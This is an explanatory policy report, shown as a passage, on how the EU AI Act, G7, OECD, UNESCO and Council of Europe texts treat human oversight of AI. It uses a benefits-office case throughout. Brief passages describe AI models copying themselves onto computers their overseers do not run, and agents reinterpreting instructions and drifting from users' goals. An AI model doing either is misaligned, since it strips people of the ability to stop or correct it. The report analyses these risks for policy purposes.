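# Human oversight of AI in international policy and what it requires

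## What is human oversight of AI, and who asks for it?

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system or its decisions and can intervene. Since the late 2010s, governments, international organisations and data protection authorities have asked for it in treaties, laws, recommendations and codes of conduct. They use much the same words for it but have different arrangements in mind. Some want a person to check a decision about an individual before it takes effect. Others want the people who run a system to be able to stop it. More recently, some have asked for governments to supervise how companies develop the most capable models.

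To see the differences, suppose a benefits office uses software to process claims for unemployment benefit. The software works out whether a claimant qualifies, for how much and for how long, and sends a recommendation to a caseworker. (The European Commission uses almost exactly this system as an example in *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples on the EU's AI Act.) One day the software misreads a gap in a woman's employment record and recommends refusing her claim.

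The caseworker might catch the mistake by comparing the AI's recommendation to refuse with the evidence, and grant the claim. If the refusal has already gone out and the claimant complains, another official can re-examine the decision. A person's re-examination of a decision already made is called human review, and it is one part of human oversight.

The office might also catch it without anyone reading the woman's file. A manager who monitors the system's output could notice that refusals of people with irregular work histories have doubled in a month, and switch off the software. A caseworker who sees one file at a time would probably miss that pattern.

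Or a regulator might inspect the company that built the software, ask how it tested the product on people with broken employment records, and order a correction. The correction would reach every office that uses the product, but it would take months, and the woman needs the money now.

An office can have any one of these arrangements without the other two, and its director could still say in good faith that the software is under human oversight. Published definitions narrow the term only somewhat. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it as at least one human operator taking an active part in monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The caseworker and the manager both fit this definition. The inspector fits poorly, and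 the EDPS focused on real-time oversight because a person can then still step in before an output takes effect.

Many official texts add the word "meaningful" to distinguish oversight that can change the outcome from formal approval. The requirements for meaningful oversight are disputed, and the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of data protection authorities, has its own definition.

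### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the vocabulary comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group that the European Commission set up in 2018. In April 2019 it published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with "human agency and oversight" at the head of seven requirements. The guidelines distinguish three approaches, and the group repeated the definitions a year later in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire with which organisations can assess themselves:

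- **Human in the loop**: a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. In the benefits office, the caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.
- **Human on the loop**: people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it once it runs. This is the manager who watches the refusal rate.
- **Human in command**: people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. The head of the office is in command if she can rule that the software may recommend granting claims but never refusing them.

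In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued alongside the guidelines, the Commission wrote that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", so it did not rank "in the loop" above the other forms of oversight. A bank that screens card payments for fraud, for example, cannot have an employee approve each one. The Commission held that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

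Usage has since shifted. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) defines the current sense of "on the loop" as supervision by people who intervene only when necessary, with no mention of the design stage. "In command" now means having the power to determine a system's high-level functioning, and a human is "out of the loop" when the system runs without human input or intervention. In everyday use, a human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, while a human on the loop monitors the system and can step in.

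The regulator has no obvious place in this scheme. "In command" comes closest, though the person in command normally works for the organisation that uses the system. The Commission said separately that public authorities must be able to exercise their oversight powers within their mandates. When officials discuss weapons or the most capable models, they often use a stronger term, "human control", to mean people's power to direct, limit and stop a system.

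In its questionnaire, the High-Level Expert Group on AI first asks which of the three approaches an organisation uses. It then asks whether the people involved have had specific training in oversight, whether there is a way to detect and respond to harmful effects, and whether there is a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. An office could describe its caseworkers as "in the loop" without having any of these measures in place.

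### The organisations, the overseer and the system

The software company and the benefits office share responsibility for the benefits software. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the company is the provider and the office is the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If the office commissions the software and puts it into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer.

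The overseer is the person who monitors the system or checks its outputs. The EDPS calls this person the "operator", which can be confusing because the AI Act uses "operator" to mean a provider, deployer, importer or other business in the supply chain.

The benefits software is also a high-risk system. Under the AI Act, this category covers systems in regulated products or in listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding on public benefits, and it brings extra duties, including human oversight. A system that only advises a caseworker can still be high-risk, because the European Commission considers how much the software influences the outcome much more than who formally makes the decision. Its examples of high-risk systems include a tool that flags applications for possible fraud and hands them to a human investigator, because the flag alone can delay or suspend a payment, and a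 chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim. A tool that only works out which official should handle an application falls outside the category, and a translation tool is exempt because it performs a narrow, preparatory task.

One reason for this strictness is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and overlook its errors. Experiments have found it even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS argues that if a caseworker accepts a refusal mainly because the computer recommended it, the decision is in effect automated. It advises deployers whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were acting alone and to organise oversight accordingly.

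Human checks can also fail for reasons other than automation bias. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, however, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in that position may see that the algorithm is wrong and still leave the category unchanged.

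The last term, frontier model, means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. The AI Act's list of definitions does not include the term. Its nearest equivalent is "high-impact capabilities", which the European Commission's text defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Governments have given these models separate attention. The International AI Safety Report 2026, guided by more than 100 independent experts, concentrates on risks linked to the most capable systems, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

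Such a model might be used in the benefits software, a coding assistant and a medical chatbot. This makes oversight difficult, because there is no single type of decision for a caseworker to check, and it is a large part of the case for overseeing how companies develop the model.

### Who asks, and with what legal force

Most texts on human oversight are not legally binding. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

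A **treaty** binds a state only if the state ratifies it, so signing is not enough. It usually affects companies only through the national laws that states use to implement it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024.

An **EU regulation**, such as the AI Act, goes further, because it applies directly to companies and public bodies in all 27 member states without needing national legislation. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the benefits software, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. In the amending law, the *Digital Omnibus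 on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council cited late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that are to supervise and assess compliance. Until the high-risk rules apply, the office's legal duties of oversight come chiefly from data protection law. Data protection authorities enforce that law and also publish advice that is not legally binding, such as the EDPS paper of 2025, in which the EDPS expressly declined to offer any legal interpretation.

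An **intergovernmental recommendation** is a text that member governments adopt together and make a political commitment to follow, though no court enforces it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that works on economic policy, has adopted one on AI, and so has UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture.

A **summit declaration** is an even lighter instrument, in which leaders or ministers state what they intend to do. It needs no ratification, and there is often no process for following it up. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies whose meetings the EU also takes part in, works largely through such declarations. The United Nations, to which nearly every state belongs, has dealt with AI mainly through General Assembly resolutions, which are also non-binding recommendations.

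A **voluntary code** is for companies. The best known is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process produced along with a set of principles. Ignoring the code is not itself illegal.

The non-binding texts still matter because what they recommend can later become law. The Commission said in 2019 that the expert group's guidelines created no new legal obligations. Five years later, the AI Act made human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

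### Five questions for comparing the texts

Legal force determines whether anyone has to comply. It leaves open what they would have to do, and there the texts differ on five points:

1. What do people oversee: a decision, a system, or the development of a system?
2. Who oversees it?
3. When?
4. With what power to intervene?
5. With what information?

For the benefits office, the answers come out like this:

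| | Caseworker checks the refusal | Office monitors the system | Regulator inspects the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What** | One decision | The system in use | Design, training and testing |
| **Who** | An employee of the deployer | A manager or technical team at the deployer | A public authority |
| **When** | Before the refusal takes effect | Throughout use | Before release, at intervals, or after an incident |
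| **Power** | Override the recommendation | Suspend the software or switch it off | Order changes, withdraw the product, impose a fine |
| **Information** | The claimant's file and the reasons for the recommendation | Logs, error rates, complaints, overrides | Technical documents, test results, incident reports |

A requirement can settle some of these points and fail on the rest. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group to scrutinise the algorithm, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied it, and when the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

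## What do the G7's own texts say about human oversight?

In 2024 the G7's labour ministers asked for "human oversight" of AI. Most of the group's best-known texts on AI do not contain the term. The Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023, the leaders' statement on AI of 2025 and the digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 contain neither "human oversight" nor "human control". They use "human-centric" or "human-centricity" without defining either.

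The term "human-centric" describes the purpose of an AI system without specifying how people will oversee it. If a minister promises human-centric software for the benefits office, a woman whose employment record was misread still cannot tell whether anyone will look at her file.

### Eleven actions for developers

The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima Process at their summit in May 2023. On 30 October they issued eleven principles, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The same day they issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which turns the principles into eleven actions and adds detail. In the accompanying *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they spoke of managing AI's risks while "keeping humankind at the center". The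 principles and the code both cover the most advanced AI systems, roughly what others call frontier models.

Neither text contains the word "oversight". "Human-centricity" comes last in a list of values that organisations should respect, which includes the rule of law, human rights and democracy. "Human-centric AI" appears once more, in the ninth action, which covers using AI for climate, health and education. The word "control" also appears, but it refers to security and access controls and to the danger that an AI system might control physical systems.

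Even so, in five of the eleven actions the G7 asks for things that an overseer would need:

| Action | What the G7 asks for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Internal and independent external tests at several points, especially before release; measures against the risks found; traceable records of development | The developer, with outside testers |
| 2. Monitoring after release | A watch for vulnerabilities, incidents, new risks and misuse, and "appropriate action" on them | The developer, with reports from users and third parties |
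| 3. Public reporting | A report on each significant new release, with test results, limitations and suitable uses | The developer, for deployers, users and the public |
| 4. Incident reporting | Exchange of evaluation reports and of information on safety risks and dangerous capabilities | Developers, with one another and with governments, civil society and academia |
| 5. Governance policies | Risk management policies, accountability processes and staff training | The developer's management and staff |

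The other six actions cover security, labels for AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

Testing under the first action includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 names dangers to look for, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-copying matters for human control because people may be unable to stop a model that has copied itself onto computers they do not run. The G7 asked developers to pay attention to this risk and reduce it, but did not ask that anyone be able to shut such a model down.

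Under the fourth action, on incident reporting, developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property. The G7 set no deadline and named no authority, so developers largely decide what the authorities see.

Suppose the benefits software runs on one of these models, and caseworkers in several cities complain that it misreads gaps in employment records. Under the second action, the model's developer should document the complaints and reduce the problem. Under the fifth, the developer's staff should know their duties in doing so. Neither action gives the benefits office much of a role beyond reporting problems.

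In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers extended the principles to people who deploy and use advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* applies the original eleven "when and as relevant and appropriate" and adds a twelfth, on digital literacy, training and sharing information about new risks. The office would now have a reason to teach its caseworkers where the software tends to go wrong. But the ministers did not ask that caseworkers check its recommendations, and the word "human" does not appear in the text.

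The code covers some of the five comparison questions much more fully than others. It calls for oversight of a whole system, from design to use, rather than of decisions about individual people. The developer checks its own system, with some outside help, before release and for as long as the system is in use. The G7 covered information thoroughly, asking for test results, known limitations, development records and incident reports. It wrote very little about the power to intervene. Developers should mitigate risks, but the G7 did not ask them to give anyone the authority to override, pause or withdraw a system. Public authorities may receive information, but the code gives them no power to act on it.

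### Can risk management stand in for oversight?

A defender of the code could reply that all this counts as human oversight, even if the code doesn't call it that, because people have to design the tests, read the results and write the policies. Some passages also imply that a person makes the decisions. Under the code, for example, developers should publish red-teaming results on whether a model is fit to leave the development stage, so presumably someone judges those results and can hold the model back. The G7 also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. A developer can follow that advice only if it can cancel a release.

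This argument is good for the release decision but much weaker for what happens afterwards. A developer could have a second AI model monitor for misuse and block suspicious requests automatically, which would fit the code's wording on monitoring even if no person followed what the system was doing. A developer can also manage a risk well on average while the woman with the gap in her record goes without her money. Nothing in the code would require a person to review the software's recommendation before the letter refusing her claim is sent.

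The G7 recommended the voluntary code to organisations while governments worked on more detailed rules, but it does not require any of this. The G7 promised tools to help keep organisations accountable, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline of the initiative.

In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) sorted the twelve principles into three groups: risk management and governance, stakeholder engagement, and ethical and societal considerations. Human oversight is not one of the groups. They found that the code fits well with G7 members' national rules, so the gap may matter less in a country whose own law requires oversight. They still wanted the G7 to add ways for people to seek redress for harm from AI, and guidelines for governments'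 own use of it. Either addition would probably help the benefits claimant more than anything in the code now.

The G7 governments knew the term. Within days of publishing the code, they signed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that the declaration covers human oversight. The code may differ because it is written for organisations that build models, which are far removed from the caseworkers who use them.

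The implicit reading is about half right. The G7 asks developers for much of the information that oversight depends on, and for release decisions that make sense only if someone can block a release. It doesn't specify who should oversee a system once an office is using it, or what that person may do.

### Decisions about workers and claimants

The G7 labour ministers met in Cagliari in September 2024 and agreed an action plan on AI at work, which is part of *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). In it, they called for "appropriate human oversight of AI-based decisions" and ways for workers to complain about bias and other violations. They added that employers should remain responsible for employment decisions even when an AI system makes them. They also recommended "risk-based human oversight" of systems that affect workers' safety, rights, privacy or career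 opportunities.

For example, under the plan, a warehouse that uses software to choose which temporary workers to keep on should tell the workers about the software and explain it if they ask. It could not blame the software for a discriminatory dismissal. Someone should also oversee the system, but the ministers did not specify whether this person must approve every dismissal or may look at the overall figures once a quarter. Separately, they suggested giving labour authorities more power to supervise employers and impose sanctions. This is oversight by a regulator, though the ministers did not call it human oversight.

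The plan commits governments to little, since the ministers offered these measures as policy options for G7 members "to consider". In 2025 the International Labour Organization and the OECD asked governments what they were doing about it and collected the answers in the G7's *Compendium of best practices*. Human oversight is among the current practices, but the examples differ a great deal:

- Germany is developing software, in a project called AI Cockpit, that would let employees check and approve an AI system's decisions or stop the system.
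- In the United Kingdom, people subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can obtain human intervention and challenge the decision, which is closer to human review.
- In Canada, 46 organisations had by 2025 joined a voluntary code on generative AI that includes adequate human oversight.

Managers might welcome more precision. In an OECD survey cited in the G7 compendium, 28% of managers said it was unclear who is accountable if an algorithmic management tool makes a wrong decision.

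The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities have also addressed decisions about individuals. They act independently of their governments, so their statements do not commit ministers or leaders. Their *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) lists rights that people should be able to exercise over generative AI tools, including the right to refuse "solely automated decisions with significant effects". The benefits claimant could use such a right if the software decided alone. But if a caseworker clicks "accept" on every recommendation, the office can argue that a person made the decision.

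In the same statement, the authorities described how one of them, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily suspended services using generative AI because of a possible breach of data protection law. It lifted the suspension after improvements in transparency and in people's rights. Its power to stop a service came from ordinary data protection law and is missing from the Hiroshima code.

A year later, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024) described these regulators as "human-centric by default", because their work already centres on human rights and the protection of individuals. They argued that they can examine AI while companies develop it and once organisations use it, and so catch problems before the technology spreads. They also asked for enough money and staff to do this. Unlike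 the G7's leaders and digital ministers, the regulators used "human-centric" to refer to supervision by a public authority.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024) warns that children and their carers may not get enough information to know how to challenge an AI-based decision. It recommends models that allow people to trace and explain how an algorithm reached a particular result.

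### "Human-centric" adoption

At Kananaskis in June 2025, the G7 leaders wrote that "a human-centric approach" to AI could increase prosperity. Most of their commitments were about getting governments and small businesses to adopt AI faster, meeting its energy needs, and helping developing countries gain access to it. They also called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI, a change from "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in the Hiroshima code.

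The promise to speed up adoption in the public sector concerns offices much like the benefits office. The leaders said that governments should respect human rights and privacy and promote transparency, fairness and accountability as they adopt AI, but they did not mention human oversight. They also committed to advancing the labour ministers' action plan, and so indirectly endorsed its call for oversight, but only in the workplace.

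The G7's digital ministers took the same approach in Paris on 29 May 2026. Their declaration uses "human-centric" twice, both times in connection with adoption. They wrote that secure, responsible and trustworthy AI with a human-centric approach is a foundation for innovation, trust and adoption. The risks they named were design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They did not mention the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

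The ministers wanted governments to understand advanced AI, and they planned discussions on making risk assessment methods easier to compare. Both would give governments the better information a regulator needs before it can inspect a developer sensibly, but not the power to intervene.

G7 leaders addressed frontier AI at Evian in June 2026 in their *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. Citing the rapid advance of frontier models, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices. The statement does not use the terms "human oversight" or "human-centric", and its requests place no new duties on developers.

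### The agentic AI paper

The digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 links to a policy paper on agentic AI that discusses human oversight. Agentic AI refers to systems that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, using tools and with limited human intervention. Inria, France's national research institute for digital science and technology, led the work and held five workshops with more than 80 participants from across the G7.

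The G7 ministers mentioned the paper in the energy and natural resources section of their declaration. They only noted "the efforts made by the French Presidency" on it, whereas elsewhere they said they "support" a set of principles on protecting minors online. The paper is therefore good evidence of what Inria thinks and of what G7 officials had in front of them, but it does not show that the seven governments agree with it.

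The declaration links to a five-page summary version of Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), dated 6 May. It objects that approaches in existing rules, such as human oversight, "seem ill-suited" to systems to which people delegate decisions or powers, such as negotiating and signing contracts. Inria preferred to adapt the rules rather than add new ones, and recommended a targeted review of several articles of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight. Its goal was "controllability", meaning that people can steer a system through oversight, constraints and intervention.

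The fuller version of Inria's paper, also titled *Agentic AI* (2026), appeared in June, after the ministers had met. It explains more clearly why agents are hard to oversee. An agent may reinterpret its instructions or set itself intermediate goals, and drift from what the user wanted. In a long chain of steps, it becomes hard to tell when and where a person should intervene.

The benefits office would notice this if it replaced its software with an agent that fetched employment records, queried the tax office, drafted the decision and sent the letter. The agent might misread the gap in the woman's record at the first step and base every later step on that error. A caseworker who saw only the finished draft would find a consistent file.

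Inria proposed control points where people can inspect the process and intervene, and limits on the tools an agent can use. It wanted organisations to decide who sets the goals, who enforces the limits and who supervises. It also wanted them to test regularly that intervention still works and that operators are ready for abnormal behaviour. But Inria was not confident that such techniques would keep pace with the growing capabilities of autonomous AI. It wrote that higher-risk uses may need additional safeguards, including "mandatory human oversight at key decision points", restricted deployment, or a delay until better controls exist.

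This is much more demanding than anything in the ministers' declaration, and it does not appear in the summary they linked. Businesses also have reason to take it seriously, since 43% of the 30 companies Inria consulted across the G7 named reliability or control risks as their biggest barrier to using agentic AI. That is a small group, but the result suggests that better control could also serve the G7's aim of faster adoption.

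In a communiqué at the end of June 2026, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) also named "the reduction of human intervention" among the potential challenges of agentic AI. They agreed to keep sharing information about these systems but set no requirement.

### Does the G7 share a definition?

None of these G7 texts defines human oversight. The labour ministers used the term for both decisions and systems, but didn't say who should do the overseeing or what powers they should have. The data protection authorities wrote about a right to refuse certain decisions and about their own work as supervisors. Inria's definition of controllability is the most precise of these statements, but no minister or leader adopted it.

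Governments may agree on what a term means even if their joint text does not define it. They may have thought the meaning obvious, or left it to national law, since the code allows each jurisdiction to apply the actions in its own way. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found overlap between members' rules, which suggests some agreement. But they also urged the G7 to develop a common vocabulary for AI governance. The compendium's examples show why this would help, since an employee who can stop a system has very different powers from an applicant who can ask for a second look.

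The claim that the G7 has no common definition of human oversight is therefore true of its own texts, but this doesn't mean that its members' definitions are incompatible. A company that wants to know what an overseer must be able to do would have to consult national law or the OECD's AI principles, on which the G7 built the Hiroshima code.

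## What do the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the United Nations require?

None of the AI texts from these four organisations currently imposes a binding duty of human oversight. The OECD, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly recommend it in non-binding texts. The Council of Europe has written a treaty on AI, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. The negotiators also moved human oversight from the treaty's articles to its commentary.

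Even so, these texts address questions that the G7 left open, such as whether anyone can switch a system off and who is accountable when it fails.

### The OECD on overriding and retiring systems

The OECD's AI principles are more explicit about intervention than the Hiroshima code. They are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which ministers revised in May 2024. Two clauses concern oversight.

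The first comes under the principle on the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. "AI actors" should put in place "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight", suited to the context and the state of the art. These safeguards should also address misuse and unintended use. AI actors include everyone with an active role in a system's life cycle, so both the software company and the benefits office have to consider oversight.

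The second clause, under robustness, security and safety, says that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to ensure that systems which risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". In the benefits office, a caseworker would override the software by granting a claim it would have refused. The company would repair the software by correcting how it treats gaps in employment records, and if that failed, the office would decommission it.

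The OECD did not specify in this clause who should have these powers. In the background note printed with the Recommendation, it wrote that they work "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, and the OECD warns that such material does not necessarily reflect its members' official views. An office could therefore argue that it needs only an automatic cut-off that halts the software when refusals pass a certain number. The first clause makes that argument harder, because an office with only a cut-off could show little human oversight.

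The OECD added the override clause in its 2024 revision. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) compares the old and new versions and finds that the OECD also replaced "human determination" with "human agency and oversight". The OECD defines neither phrase, but in ordinary language, determining an outcome means deciding it, while overseeing a system may only mean watching it and stepping in when needed. The new wording is arguably looser about individual decisions, and the override clause partly makes up for this by adding a power over the system.

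The rise of generative AI prompted much of the revision. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) concluded that the principles were still fit for purpose but should outline ways to deal with harm or undesired behaviour throughout a system's life.

Under the Recommendation, AI actors should also explain in plain language, where feasible and useful, which data, factors and logic led to a decision. The adopted text links this explanation to both understanding and challenging a result, although Giardini and Fritz read the revision as linking it to challenging a result rather than understanding it. The woman with the gap in her employment record should be able to find out how the software treated the gap, and to dispute it. The OECD did not add a requirement that a person consider her challenge.

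The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* reports that 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the principles by the 2024 update. The OECD tracks implementation mainly through a survey of national policies, which contained about 850 initiatives from adhering governments by January 2024. This count measures government activity on AI policy but not whether caseworkers can override a system.

### UNESCO on responsibility

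UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. One of its ten principles is "human oversight and determination". The OECD later dropped the word "determination" from its own principles.

UNESCO distinguishes individual oversight from "inclusive public oversight". A caseworker who checks a benefits refusal exercises individual oversight. UNESCO does not define the latter, but a parliamentary inquiry into the benefits software, or a regulator's inspection involving claimants' groups, would plausibly count as public oversight. The distinction matters because a caseworker can correct one refusal but has no say in whether the government should use such software at all. However, UNESCO asks for public oversight only "as appropriate" and does not specify which decisions call for it.

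The distinction follows from UNESCO's rule that states should make sure it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, to physical persons or existing legal entities. Under this rule, the office could not tell the claimant that the software made the mistake and nobody is to blame. But the rule does not require a named official to answer for her case, because the ministry or the software company could bear the responsibility as an organisation. UNESCO also advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, which would allow a company to shift liability to its own product.

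UNESCO says people may hand over control to an AI system in limited contexts, for instance because it works better, but the choice to do so remains theirs. It also says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and that a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions, such as a car's emergency braking system, which has to act before the driver could approve anything. UNESCO does not list the exceptions, so a hospital that wanted software to decide which patients get intensive care could try to claim one, though it would have to explain why a doctor could not make the final decision.

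The passage most useful to the benefits claimant comes under transparency. People should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to put their case to a designated member of staff who can review and correct it. Neither the OECD's principles nor the Hiroshima code provides for human review with the power to correct a decision.

### What the Council of Europe's treaty obliges states to do

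The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that ratify it must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which would include the benefits office. For other private actors, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exemption would cover much of what a company does internally before it releases a frontier model.

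Article 8 of the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" that suit the context and the risks, but it does not specify that the oversight must be human. The *Explanatory Report* (2024), a commentary published with the treaty, defines oversight very broadly to include audits, certification, supervisory authorities, ethical guidelines and education programmes. States are only "encouraged" to include human oversight among these measures.

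Article 14, on remedies, requires states to ensure that relevant information about any system that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. Those people must receive enough information to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed", and they must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

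Under Article 15, people must have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. States must also try to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

The convention's strictest requirements concern supervision by public bodies. Under Article 16, states must have measures to identify and reduce risks, including monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. They must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or ban. Article 26 requires each state to set up or designate at least one independent mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty, with the powers, expertise and resources to do this.

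If the treaty applied to the benefits office, the woman should receive enough information to contest the refusal and have somewhere to complain. The Council of Europe adds that an effective remedy must be able to directly put the situation right, so an authority that could only apologise would not be enough. But each state decides for itself whether the software's effect on human rights is "significant" and what "substantially informed" means, and either decision could prevent her from getting these protections. No article requires a caseworker to look at her file before the refusal takes effect.

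### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the EU and 20 states as signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

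The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty would enter into force more than three months after the fifth ratification.

States may apply the convention differently, as their declarations on private companies already show. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the convention's principles to private actors directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures" without naming them.

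### How human oversight dropped out of the treaty

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law at the University of Cagliari, examined whether the treaty nevertheless contains a duty of human oversight, first in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (2025) and then in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard* (2026). By human oversight Amoroso means a person's direct involvement in reviewing, approving or overruling individual outputs, which is narrower than the supervision in Article 8. The drafts show the idea shrinking at each stage:

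- **December 2020:** A preparatory committee's feasibility study lists "sufficient human control and oversight" among the principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee.
- **December 2021:** The committee recommends, for the public sector, a mandatory right to human review of decisions that an AI system takes or informs.
- **June 2022 and January 2023:** The first two drafts contain a right to human review and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.
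- **July 2023:** The right to human review has gone from the safeguards. The option of dealing with a human remains.
- **December 2023:** That option has gone too. A phrase in brackets recognises the importance of human review or oversight.
- **2024:** The final text omits the phrase.

When the Council of Europe (2023) published the December version, it stated that the draft did not preclude the final outcome, so supporters of human review still had some reason for hope. Its Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard in March 2024, and its Parliamentary Assembly warmly welcomed the finished draft a month later. Governments left Article 15 unchanged, although according to Amoroso the Assembly had also voted unanimously to ask for a reference to human review there.

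The sequence of drafts is well documented, but the drafting group met behind closed doors, so the public record does not explain the deletions. The explanation rests on press reports, cited by Amoroso, that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement. Amoroso also cites critics who thought that European governments gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all signed, but none has ratified.

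### Does the commentary create a duty?

Human oversight remained in the explanatory report. The Council of Europe wrote that where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", with humans reviewing the decision before or after it is made. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its operator, and overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. As Amoroso points out, this is almost word for word a recital of the EU AI Act.

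The weight of that passage depends on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. That context can include a separate document if all the parties agreed to it, or accepted it, in connection with the treaty. Article 32 allows the use of supplementary sources, such as the preparatory work, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is ambiguous, obscure or manifestly unreasonable.

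Amoroso treated the explanatory report as a lesser aid to interpreting the treaty, because the drafters wrote that the report does not provide "an authoritative interpretation" of it. Amoroso reached this view although there was a case for treating the report as context, since government experts helped draft it and no state seems to have formally dissented. The report can help explain the vague phrase "effective procedural guarantees", for which its only example is human oversight. Because the drafters wrote "should" and "for instance", Amoroso concluded that human oversight is the preferred but not mandatory way to comply with Article 15.

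### The argument from human rights law

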